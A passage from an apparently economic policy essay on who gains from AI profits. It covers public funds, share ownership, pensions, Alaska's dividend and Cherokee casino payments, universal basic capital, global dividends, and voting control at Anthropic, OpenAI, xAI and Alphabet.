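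Buying the whole stock market gives less protection than it once did. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) uses a narrower group of seven, whose share of the index grew from just over a fifth in 2022 to about a third. Some of these companies, such as Apple, earn most of their money outside AI, so not all of that 40% depends on it.

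### A public fund after a 60% fall

Suppose a public fund holds $100 billion of AI shares and pays out 3% of its value each year. Its first payment is $3 billion. If the shares then fall by 60%, which is less than the railway shares fell, the fund is worth $40 billion and the payment drops to $1.2 billion.

The shares would have to rise by 150% to make up the loss. If they return 7% a year and the fund keeps paying out 3%, the recovery takes about 23 years. If politicians refuse to cut the payment, the fund pays out 7.5% of its value a year while earning 7%, and it eventually runs out of money.

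A $100 billion whole-market fund with 40% in AI shares would fall to $76 billion if AI shares lost 60% and all other shares kept their value, or to $64 billion if the other shares also fell by 20%. It would recover in about 7 to 11 years on the same assumptions.

### Labs, suppliers or the whole market

The next table shows what $100 invested in each type of company would be worth under four possible outcomes. The whole-market fund has 5% in labs, 35% in their suppliers and 60% in other companies. The returns are invented, and only the comparison between the columns matters.

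| Outcome | Labs | AI suppliers | Other companies | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs keep the gains | $300 | $120 | $100 | $117 |
| Chips and power stay scarce | $50 | $200 | $100 | $133 |
| AI gets cheap and its users profit | $40 | $80 | $150 | $120 |
| The boom ends in a crash | $40 | $40 | $80 | $64 |

Holding only labs makes sense for a fund that receives the shares free, or for one whose managers have good reason to think other investors underestimate the labs. Anthropic's growth supports that bet, but its computing costs and Nordhaus's historical evidence count against it. Suppliers have stronger profits today, but they would not protect a fund in a crash because their biggest customers are the companies that would be in trouble.

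A government that has to pay the market price and can't predict the winner should buy the whole market. It gives up the chance of tripling its money, but loses much less if it is wrong. It also gains when ordinary companies profit from cheap AI, which neither of the narrower funds does. If the gains go to customers instead, even a whole-market fund will earn little extra, and the government will need taxes if it wants to help displaced workers.

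Anthropic's next few annual reports should help show who is getting the gains. If labs can keep them, Anthropic's computing costs should fall well below 57% of revenue as long-term capacity replaces short contracts, and it should be able to hold its prices for months after an open-weight model matches one of its models. If suppliers have the lasting advantage, Nvidia's margins should stay high even once chips are plentiful. Thin margins at both labs and suppliers, with steadily falling prices for the same quality of work, would mean customers are getting most of the benefit. OpenAI's prospectus, which Parekh expects in 2027, would show whether Anthropic's costs are typical of a frontier lab.

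## Who gains under each arrangement, and by how much

Whatever profits the labs and their suppliers keep will go to their shareholders, and most shares belong to a small part of the population.

### Who owns American shares

The US Federal Reserve estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, the richest 10% of households owned 88% of the stocks and mutual funds held outside pensions and retirement accounts. The next 40% owned 11%, and the bottom half owned 0.6% (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*). The top 1% alone owned about half of the total in late 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures. *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) puts their share at more than half.

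Wealth other than shares is less concentrated, partly because many more families own a home than a share portfolio. The top 1% own 32.5% of all household wealth and the bottom half own 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026).

An earlier Federal Reserve release put the bottom half's share of stocks and funds at 1.1% for the first quarter of 2026, and poorer households are unlikely to have lost almost half their share in three months. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* says the Fed surveys families only every three years and forecasts the quarters after the latest survey. The Fed published the results of its 2025 survey in October, so the drop may be a correction. Either way, the bottom half owns about 1% of stocks and funds, or less.

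The share of stocks and funds owned by households between the middle and the top tenth also fell, from 21.2% in the third quarter of 2002 to 11.6% in early 2026, Federal Reserve data show. Meanwhile, stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27% at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

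### How far retirement plans spread the gains

Many people who would never open a brokerage account own shares through a retirement plan. In a Fed survey cited by The Motley Fool, 61% of American adults had a retirement savings account in 2025. But most accounts held by poorer families are small. Beren (2026) reports in *58% of Americans Own Stocks* that the typical holding in the bottom half was $12,600 in the 2022 survey. Liverance calculates that the top 10% own about 82% of shares even when retirement accounts are counted.

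Pension wealth is still much less concentrated at the top than other share ownership. The top 1% own about 12% of the wealth in defined-contribution plans, such as 401(k)s, where each saver owns an account that rises and falls with its investments. They own about 7% of the wealth in defined-benefit plans, which include most US state plans and pay a pension set by a formula. Both percentages combine Federal Reserve figures for the top 0.1% and the rest of the top 1%.

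Pensions spread share ownership more widely in Sweden than in the United States. Almost every Swedish worker takes part in the state system, whereas an American in a low-paid job may have no employer plan. The Swedish system puts 2.5% of each worker's pensionable income into investment funds. Savers who don't choose a fund go into AP7 Såfa, a state-run default that holds global shares until the saver is 55 and then gradually adds bonds. Someone with a pensionable income of 300,000 kronor a year therefore puts 7,500 kronor into the market without making any decision.

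The Swedish stakes are still unequal. Contributions rise with pay up to a ceiling, so a worker with twice the income gets twice as much of any AI gain, and someone who has rarely worked gets very little. Younger workers also have small accounts because they have had little time to save, and AI may change their careers the most.

### Why a pension plan's gain may not reach its members

A gain on AI shares doesn't change the formula that sets members' pensions in a defined-benefit plan, but it can reduce what the state has to pay in. Suppose a plan owes its members $100 billion, has $80 billion, and makes $4 billion on AI shares. The shortfall drops from $20 billion to $16 billion. If the state was filling the gap over 20 years, it can now pay in about $200 million less each year, ignoring interest.

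Members benefit a little, because a better-funded plan is less likely to raise workers' contributions or cut future pensions. In a public plan, most of the gain goes to taxpayers, or to whoever benefits from the extra spending the state can afford. In a company plan, it goes to the employer. In *Hughes Aircraft v. Jacobson* (1999), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of an overfunded plan had no claim on its surplus, even though they had paid into it. A company that closes an overfunded plan can usually take back the surplus after paying tax on it.

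The Court went further in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020). Two retirees accused their plan's managers of bad investments that had lost about $750 million. The Court ruled 5–4 that they couldn't sue, because their monthly payments would be the same whether they won or lost the case.

The most evenly spread kind of pension wealth passes on the least of an AI boom to its members. In return, members are protected if AI shares crash, because the employer or taxpayer has to cover the losses. Some plans split the risk. Wisconsin's state system raises pensions after good years and can take those increases back after bad ones, as it did after the 2008 crash. A union that wants its members to share in AI's returns could bargain for a similar rule, but would have to accept the possible cuts.

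### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982, so it has the longest record of what happens when a government pays investment income directly to the public. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Anyone who has lived in the state for a full calendar year and intends to stay can claim the dividend, and parents can claim it for their children. The state originally planned to pay longer-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982.

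Economists' main worry about payments like Alaska's annual dividend is that people will work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska after the payments began in 1982 with a weighted mix of other states whose workforces had resembled Alaska's before then. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%.

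Jones and Marinescu think two effects offset each other. Some people work less when they have extra money, but residents also spend the dividend in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. Employment held up better in industries that sell locally than in those that sell to the rest of the world, as this explanation predicts.

Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer found a less favorable result in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2023). They compared months and years with larger and smaller payments, and estimated that an extra $1,000 per person reduces labor market activity by about 0.8% over a year. The two studies are partly compatible, because the same number of people can have jobs but work slightly fewer hours. Neither study provides much evidence about a dividend large enough to live on, because Alaska's is usually $1,000 or $2,000, and few people can give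 up a job for that.

Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that Alaska's dividend keeps 15,000 to 25,000 residents above the poverty line each year, or roughly 2% to 3% of the population. The effect is especially important in remote Indigenous villages, where paid work is scarce and goods are expensive.

The Alaska dividend's effect on inequality is disputed. An equal payment should reduce income inequality at first, because $1,000 adds proportionally more to a small income. But Kozminski and Baek (2017) studied several decades of Alaska's income distribution and concluded that the dividend had increased inequality in both the short and the long run. That could happen if richer residents invested their payments and poorer ones spent them. A simpler possibility is that oil booms raised both the dividend and the highest incomes, which is hard to rule out with yearly data from one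 state. The finding is a reason to doubt that a small dividend will greatly change the distribution of income, but it is weak evidence that a dividend increases inequality.

Paying everyone on the same day has side effects too. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found that police in Anchorage dealt with 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after the payment and 10% more over the following four weeks, while property crime fell by 8%. Monthly payments might avoid some of the harm.

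### The fight over Alaska's payout

Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so a larger dividend leaves less money for schools and police. Oil revenue collapsed after 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature and the governor, even though state law sets a formula for it.

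Alaska's dividend cut had the same effect as a tax of about $1,000 on every resident. It took 10% of the income of a family of four earning $40,000 and 1% of the income of one earning $400,000. Economists at the University of Alaska had compared ways to close the state's deficit that year and found that cutting the dividend would hurt poor families the most.

Since 2018 Alaska law has limited withdrawals from the state's fund to about 5% of its average value, to cover both the dividend and public services. The limit protects the fund but doesn't settle how to divide the money between the two. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year by promising a dividend of around $3,000. In 2019 he vetoed $130 million of funding for the state university. After protests and a campaign to recall him, he settled for a cut of $70 million over three years.

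The dividend's popularity has protected the fund for more than 40 years, because residents notice when politicians want to spend the fund's money, but it hasn't protected the size of the payment. An American AI fund would face a similar fight, particularly under Senator Sanders's bill, which would let Congress spend the money on services instead of checks.

### The Eastern Cherokee casino payments

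Larger payments have had clearer effects. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina opened a casino in 1997 and has shared half the profits equally among its members. It spent the other half on services such as health care. In the early years each adult received about $4,000 a year, in two payments. The tribe kept children's money in trust until they grew up.

Researchers were already following 1,420 local children in a mental health study that had begun several years earlier. About a quarter of them were Cherokee, so the researchers could compare families that received the money with neighbors who didn't. Costello and colleagues (2003) found that behavioral problems fell among children whose families had risen out of poverty, until they had no more symptoms than children who had never been poor.

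Akee and colleagues (2010) followed the children into early adulthood. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21 and a 22% lower chance of having committed a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents didn't work less. But Bruckner and colleagues (2011) found more accidental deaths among the Cherokee in the months when large payments arrived.

This is impressive evidence about what steady capital income can do for poor families, though the casino also brought jobs, and the tribe is small. The payments were also large. A couple received around $8,000 a year at 1990s prices, whereas a 5% public stake in the leading labs would pay a family of four about $140.

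### Paying the money out or saving it

A government that captures part of AI's returns can hand the money to citizens now or keep it in a fund. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares the two in a computer model with 2,000 simulated people. The model country resembles Britain and buys its AI from a foreign company. That company charges a markup worth a quarter of the value that AI and office workers produce, or about 13% of the country's output. The money leaves the country as license fees, which ordinary corporate tax misses because they count as a business cost.

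Wossnig measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and 1 if one person has everything.

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Wealth Gini | Government's net wealth, in years of output | Capital owned by foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI | 0% | 0.544 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 10% levy on AI sales, saved | 3.7% | 0.535 | 2.8 | 51% |
| 30% tax on license fees, paid out equally | 4.0% | 0.506 | 0.9 | 40% |

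The levy and the license fee tax raise similar amounts. Paying the money out produces the lowest Gini coefficient, while saving it triples the government's wealth. The levy and the tax also slow the foreign company's purchases of local businesses by leaving it less profit to spend.

But the Gini here covers only private wealth, so it leaves out everyone's claim on the public fund. Adding an equal amount *E* to everyone's wealth multiplies the Gini by *W* ÷ (*W* + *E*), where *W* is average private wealth. If private wealth averaged three years of output in every case, counting public wealth would lower the Gini to about 0.28 when the government saves the money and 0.39 when it pays it out, so saving would look more equal. The right comparison depends on whether people can count on the fund. Alaska's experience suggests that they can count on the fund continuing to exist more than they can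 count on their payment from it.

The results depend heavily on assumptions. Wossnig chose the size of the markup for illustration, and a competitive AI market would shrink it. The license fee tax is higher than most tax treaties allow. If the foreign company supplied less AI in response to the taxes, output could be about a fifth lower, and residents might lose more than they gained from the payments. In the main version of the model, the foreign company also spends all its profit on local assets. If it took the profit home as goods instead, it would own none of the country's capital, though the country would still be poorer.

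Wossnig also tests a country that, like the US, owns its AI companies. The Gini rises to 0.60 because the markup goes to local shareholders instead of leaving the country. An annual 5% wealth tax brings it down to about the level of the country that imports AI.

Growiec and colleagues also show algebraically that foreign ownership reduces inequality at home only by making the country poorer. A low Gini coefficient is therefore not proof that a country is getting a good deal from AI.

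### What universal basic capital changes

Universal basic capital gives each person a claim on capital income, for instance through equal shares in a national fund. Growiec and colleagues explain its effect by splitting inequality into parts. In an economy where people still do some essential work, their formula is

inequality = *s*²*C* + (1 − *s*)²*L* + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*V*

- *s* is the share of national income that goes to capital.
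- *C* measures how unequally people own capital.
- *L* measures how unequally people can earn from work.
- *V* measures how far the same people have both.

Suppose *C* is 4, *L* is 1 and *V* is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but capital is in fact distributed more unequally than earning ability. If capital receives 40% of income, inequality is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.24, or 1.24. If AI does all the work and capital receives all the income, only the *C* term remains, and inequality rises to 4.

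If universal basic capital halves *C* and leaves the other two unchanged, inequality falls by about a quarter in today's economy and by half in the fully automated one, so the policy has more effect as wages matter less. A basic income funded by a tax on capital can do the same for people's incomes, but it leaves the capital with its present owners, who then have a reason to campaign for a lower tax. Governments must also keep raising a basic income as the economy grows, whereas a share of capital grows without a new law.

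Growiec and colleagues add the condition that people must not be able to sell their shares or collect other people's. Russia had no such rule in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. But a ban on selling also means that a family can't sell its share to pay for a medical emergency or start a business.

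The paper makes no numerical forecast. It doesn't model how companies set prices or how much people save, and it assumes that inequality in capital ownership would otherwise stay the same. If people saved less because the state had given them capital, part of the benefit would disappear.

### Splitting $1 trillion

To compare these arrangements, suppose AI produces a $1 trillion gain and someone pays it all out in cash. The table shows this sum divided in proportion to the shares that American households now own outside pensions, equally among 342 million US residents, or equally among the world's 8.3 billion people. It treats half of households as half of residents, and the top 1% as owning half of the shares.

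| Person | By current shareholdings | Equal national dividend | Equal world dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in the top 1% | $146,000 | $2,924 | $120 |
| American in the next 9% | $12,300 | $2,924 | $120 |
| American in the next 40% | $800 | $2,924 | $120 |
| American in the bottom half | $35 | $2,924 | $120 |
| Person in another country | $0 | $0 | $120 |

An American in the bottom half gets about 80 times as much from the national dividend as from current shareholdings. Even the world dividend, which sends about 96% of the money abroad, gives that person more than three times as much as current shareholdings do.

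The first column is a simplification. The $35 is an average, and many people would get nothing. Retirement accounts would raise the bottom half's share somewhat. If it reached 2%, which may be generous, the average would be $117. Foreign investors own roughly a fifth of American shares, which would reduce every American's figure in that column. The gains would also be more concentrated if they went mainly to a young lab, because its founders, staff and early backers own much of the company.

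No proposal in American politics would share the whole trillion. In the next table, the public receives part of it in equal shares and shareholders keep the rest. The figures leave out any effect on investment.

| Part of the gain the public receives | Total for an American in the bottom half |
|---|---|
| None | $35 |
| 5%, as in OpenAI's reported offer | $179 |
| 21%, the US corporate tax rate | $642 |
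| 50%, as in Sanders's bill | $1,480 |

A 5% stake would give this person five times as much, but still under $200. The payment would be much smaller if a permanent fund kept the money and paid out 5% a year. The public's half of the trillion would then pay each resident about $73 a year, but it could do so for generations. The figure in the tax row also depends on the government paying out the whole sum, which it might instead spend on services or use to reduce its debt.

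Anyone who owns less than the average value of shares gains if part of the return on all shares is instead paid out equally to every resident. American households held about $56 trillion in stocks and funds outside pensions in late 2025, or roughly $165,000 per resident, judging by Federal Reserve figures for the top 1% and the next 9%. A family of four could therefore own $600,000 of shares and still gain, provided the change didn't discourage much investment. A very large majority could therefore favor a public stake.

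### People in countries without AI companies

Most people live in countries that have no frontier AI lab and own little of the labs elsewhere. A call center worker in Nairobi or Manila could lose their job to an American model without receiving anything from a US fund.

People in these countries will gain mainly from cheap AI. A nurse who uses a free model to check a diagnosis benefits without owning a share. If competition keeps prices low, such gains could be worth more to poor countries than any dividend. But cheap AI doesn't replace the income of someone whose customers abroad no longer need them.

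Pension and index funds won't help many people in sub-Saharan Africa. In most of the region, fewer than one worker in five pays into a pension, and the funds that exist invest heavily in local government debt. A sovereign wealth fund helps only if the state has money to invest. A US public stake would pay US residents. Company pledges can benefit people in other countries, as the windfall clause was meant to, but Anthropic hasn't said whether its public benefit fund will.

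Governments can also tax the AI that foreign companies sell to their residents, as in Wossnig's simulation. They have found this difficult in practice because the US objects to taxes that fall mainly on its companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that depends on American models would find it even harder to resist US pressure.

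A proposed international agreement, negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would have avoided such disputes by dividing up the right to tax. It would have applied to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. Countries where their customers live could have taxed a quarter of the profit above that margin. If a lab had $100 billion in sales and $30 billion in profit, $20 billion would be above the margin, and those countries could tax $5 billion between them. A country with 0.1% of the lab's sales could tax $5 million of that and, at a rate of 30%, would collect $1.5 million.

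The agreement never took effect, because it needed American approval. It would have favored rich countries, since they buy the most. Africa has about 19% of the world's people but roughly 3% of its output. If AI sales follow output, a split by sales would give Africans about a sixth of what they would get from an equal split per person.

International law has one precedent for sharing profits more widely. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay part of their value to an international body. The payments start at 1% in the sixth year of production and rise to 7% by the twelfth. The body must share the money fairly among member countries, with particular regard for the poorest. Governments accepted this in 1982, when hardly anyone could drill that far out, which supports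 the windfall clause's idea of agreeing early. But the US never ratified the convention, and a similar treaty on AI would achieve little without the US.

An equal world dividend is politically unlikely, because each American would receive $120 instead of the $2,924 that a national dividend could pay. Supporters of a national dividend can argue that a government's first duty is to its own citizens, who also bear a public fund's losses. Supporters of a world dividend reply that people everywhere wrote the text used to train the models, and that money does more good where people have less. A $120 dividend would raise the income of someone living on $1,000 a year by 12%.

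Paying only the world's poorest people would cost Americans less than an equal world dividend. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. If Americans kept 90% of the trillion and split the other 10% among those people, each would get $125, slightly more than the world dividend would give them. Each American would still receive $2,632.

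## Whether owning shares gives a say in how an AI company is run

A dividend would give people money from AI, but no say over what AI companies build or whom they sell it to. Many supporters of public ownership want both. A company can sell claims on its profits without selling votes, and Anthropic has done so on a large scale. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company but can't vote for directors. The seven founders together own less than Amazon, but if four of them agree, they win any general shareholder vote.

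### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Founders of technology companies often keep more votes than their financial stake would give them. In 2025, 41% of US companies that went public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic has five classes, described in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

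| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, many earlier investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google, other suppliers, the public benefit fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
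| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most questions that go to shareholders. The founders' Class F shares give them 50.1% of that vote, however many new Class A shares Anthropic sells (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Selling new shares does reduce the founders' share of the profits.

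The founders hold their Class F share through a company, Founder LLC, and a majority of its members decides how to vote. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the seven can therefore control the result. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which carry some of the other 49.9% of the votes.

Founders can keep voting power after donating shares. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their shares, but Lichtenberg explains that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote donated shares held by two charities.

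### What a fund with 5% of the Class A shares could decide

A public fund that bought 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares would own about 3.5% of the company, because Class A makes up roughly 70% of Anthropic once the stock held by Amazon, Google and the other suppliers is set aside. The purchase would cost about $55 billion at the price on 3 December 2026. It would give the fund about 2.5% of the general vote, because Class A holders share 49.9% of that vote.

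| Decision | What the fund can do |
|---|---|
| Electing three of the directors | Cast 2.5% of the votes, which can't change the result if the founders agree |
| Electing the other four directors | Nothing, because the trust elects them |
| Approving a merger | Cast 2.5% of the general vote |
| Releasing a model, setting prices or refusing a customer | Nothing directly, because managers and directors decide |
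| Putting a proposal to other shareholders | Submit one after holding the shares for a year, though the founders can defeat it |
| Suing over the duty to weigh the public benefit | Sue, because its stake is far above the $2 million minimum |
| Selling the shares | Sell whenever it likes |

Even an investor who bought every Class A share, for more than $1 trillion, would be outvoted by the founders, 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic says in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". But Delaware law gives a class of shareholders its own vote on charter changes that would harm that class's rights. In that vote, the fund would cast its full 5%, and the Class F share wouldn't count.

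The fund would also matter more if the founders couldn't agree, because the Class F votes would then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes favored a proposal, 60% of Class F votes would too, and the proposal would pass. Seven founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but a deadlock could happen more easily if one founder left, since the other six could divide evenly.

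The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors by themselves, and the trust would still fill the other four seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms. If one of the three seats fell in each group, shareholders would need three annual elections to replace all three directors.

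Anthropic's own public benefit fund has no vote because its shares are Class N. A government that accepted a gift of shares from a lab without checking their class might likewise get 5% of the profits but no say in how the company is run.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule it

The trust is Anthropic's main answer to the worry that its seven founders control the company. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, though one of the five places was empty when Anthropic listed. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and shareholders and the public have no part in the choice.

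The right to elect four of seven directors doesn't always give the trust a working majority. In early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties, so he could usually have decided the vote if the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three. Zinner adds that under the new structure, one of the trust's four seats has an extra approval requirement.

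Two accounts of the trust's other powers seem to conflict but can both be true, because the trustees work through the directors they elect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a secretive trust that can stop company decisions, while Popular AI cites Anthropic's statement that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The October charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the directors elected by the trust time to object.

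Shareholders' influence also depends on whether they can override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by people who helped design the trust, explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees. The required majority was to rise over time, as the technology became more powerful. A paper that Fortune (2026) described in June rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but identified this investor override as the key difference between them. The charter itself contained no such override. Loops found that converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several share classes, and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

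Anthropic published that agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. On that reading, the people who can restrain the trustees mostly work at Anthropic. Rijo reports that employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock, which keeps that vote inside the company too.

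Such an arrangement makes sense as protection against an unaccountable trust that wrecks the business. It is less reassuring if founders and staff, who own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, come to care too much about the share price, which is the danger the trust was supposed to guard against.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's ordinary shareholders don't choose its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, appoints and removes every OpenAI director. Microsoft has no such power, even though its stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's when OpenAI reorganized in October 2025.

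The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for that reorganization allow the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. At least two Foundation directors, including the head of the safety committee, must not serve on the company's board. The committee's head, Zico Kolter, was the first director to meet this requirement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

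These powers are clearer than Anthropic's about who can stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to leave such a decision to the board. But OpenAI's safety rules leave the first decision to its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he chooses, so the committee has to step in to change it. Many Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

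OpenAI's history is another reason for caution. In November 2023 a nonprofit board with full legal control fired Altman. Employees revolted, and investors, who had no vote, pressed for his return. They got it four days later, and most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review found that a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over safety, had prompted the firing.

The conditions could also change. One critic quoted by Fortune expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price. Investors could still have some influence over the terms before the listing, even if they have no votes after it.

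### Founder control at SpaceX and Alphabet

Elon Musk controls xAI through his votes in SpaceX, which bought it, rather than through a foundation or trust. According to press reports from before the purchase, he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and about 79% of its votes. SpaceX then issued new shares worth about a quarter of its own value to buy xAI, and sold about 4% of the company to the public. Even if the new shares carried as many votes as the old ones and Musk received none of them, he would have kept about 60% of the votes.

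SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law allows listed companies to refuse proposals from shareholders who own less than $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares. Norway's $1.2 billion stake would be large enough, but a saver with $10,000 in an index fund could not submit a proposal.

At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Class A shares have one vote, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of Class B, which gives them just over half of the votes. Other shareholders therefore can't outvote them, even though both stepped back from running the company in 2019. Class A carries only about 40% of the votes. Norway's 1.17% stake, worth $50 billion, carries about half a percent if it is spread evenly across the two publicly traded classes.

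### How outside owners have used their votes

Shareholder proposals about AI are some of the clearest tests of whether owning shares gives a say in how a company is run. Shareholders have been filing them at technology companies for several years. Most are requests for a report and wouldn't bind the directors even if they passed.

| Company and date | Request | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
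| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where AI training data comes from | About 36% |
| Tesla, November 2025 | Invest in xAI | 43%, counting abstentions |

The low figures at Meta and Alphabet partly reflect founder control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes, so 17% of the total is more than 40% of the votes he doesn't control. At Alphabet, a proposal to give every share one vote has repeatedly failed. It usually gets about 30% of the votes, which must include most of those the founders don't control.

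Founder control can't explain Amazon's 10%, because Amazon has one class of stock with one vote per share. Much of the explanation is that fund managers, rather than savers, cast the votes attached to index funds, and the biggest managers have mostly sided with company directors. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals at US companies in 2024, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it considered worldwide in the year to June 2024. Both firms now let some investors choose a voting policy, but most people with a retirement account have probably never heard of the option.

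Tesla's vote on investing in xAI comes closest to a direct shareholder decision about owning part of a frontier lab. Shareholders cast about 1.06 billion votes for the investment and 916 million against, while holders of another 473 million shares abstained. Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed. But the vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 the company agreed to invest $2 billion. Shareholders who had abstained or voted against the investment also became part-owners of xAI through their Tesla shares.

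Norway's fund is more active than most. It publishes its voting decisions five days before each meeting, and it supported the AI proposal at Apple. At Microsoft in December 2025, it backed a proposal for a report on operating in countries with serious human rights problems, and opposed Satya Nadella's pay and his re-election as chair of the board. It lost all of these votes. The fund's own rules limit it to 10% of any company's voting shares, so it needs other shareholders' support to win.

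Pension funds don't always agree on how a company should be run. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on a package that could give Musk up to $1 trillion in stock. He had said he wanted enough votes to keep a strong influence over the "robot army" he planned to build. Norway's fund and CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, opposed the package. Florida's state board, which invests for public employees there, supported it. The package passed with more than 75% of the vote.

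Shareholders may now find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. For the meeting season that ran to September 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot, which made it less risky for a company to drop one. The proposals that reach a vote may therefore reflect what outside owners want less accurately than they did two years ago.

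### Shareholders who have contracts

Some owners can influence a company without votes by attaching conditions to their funding. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that some of Amazon's money depends on computing milestones. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. On the full $42 billion, the extra four percentage points would cost about $1.7 billion a year.

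Anthropic's managers have to consider these terms when they plan the year's spending, but they can ignore a 2.5% vote. Anthropic has other suppliers and had raised well over $100 billion by the end of November, so it can risk disagreeing with any one of them. But a pension fund that bought the same number of shares couldn't put pressure on Anthropic by withholding funding or delivering chips late.

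### Do weak votes protect the mission or the founders?

Anthropic has a reasonable case for limiting its shareholders' power. A company that promises to weigh the public benefit will sometimes have to give up money. Suppose Anthropic's directors refuse a contract that would have added $20 billion to the company's value, because they think the customer would misuse Claude. The fund with 3.5% of Anthropic misses out on a $700 million gain. The fund's managers may admire the decision, but they have a duty to their members, and an investor who promised to replace the directors could win their votes.

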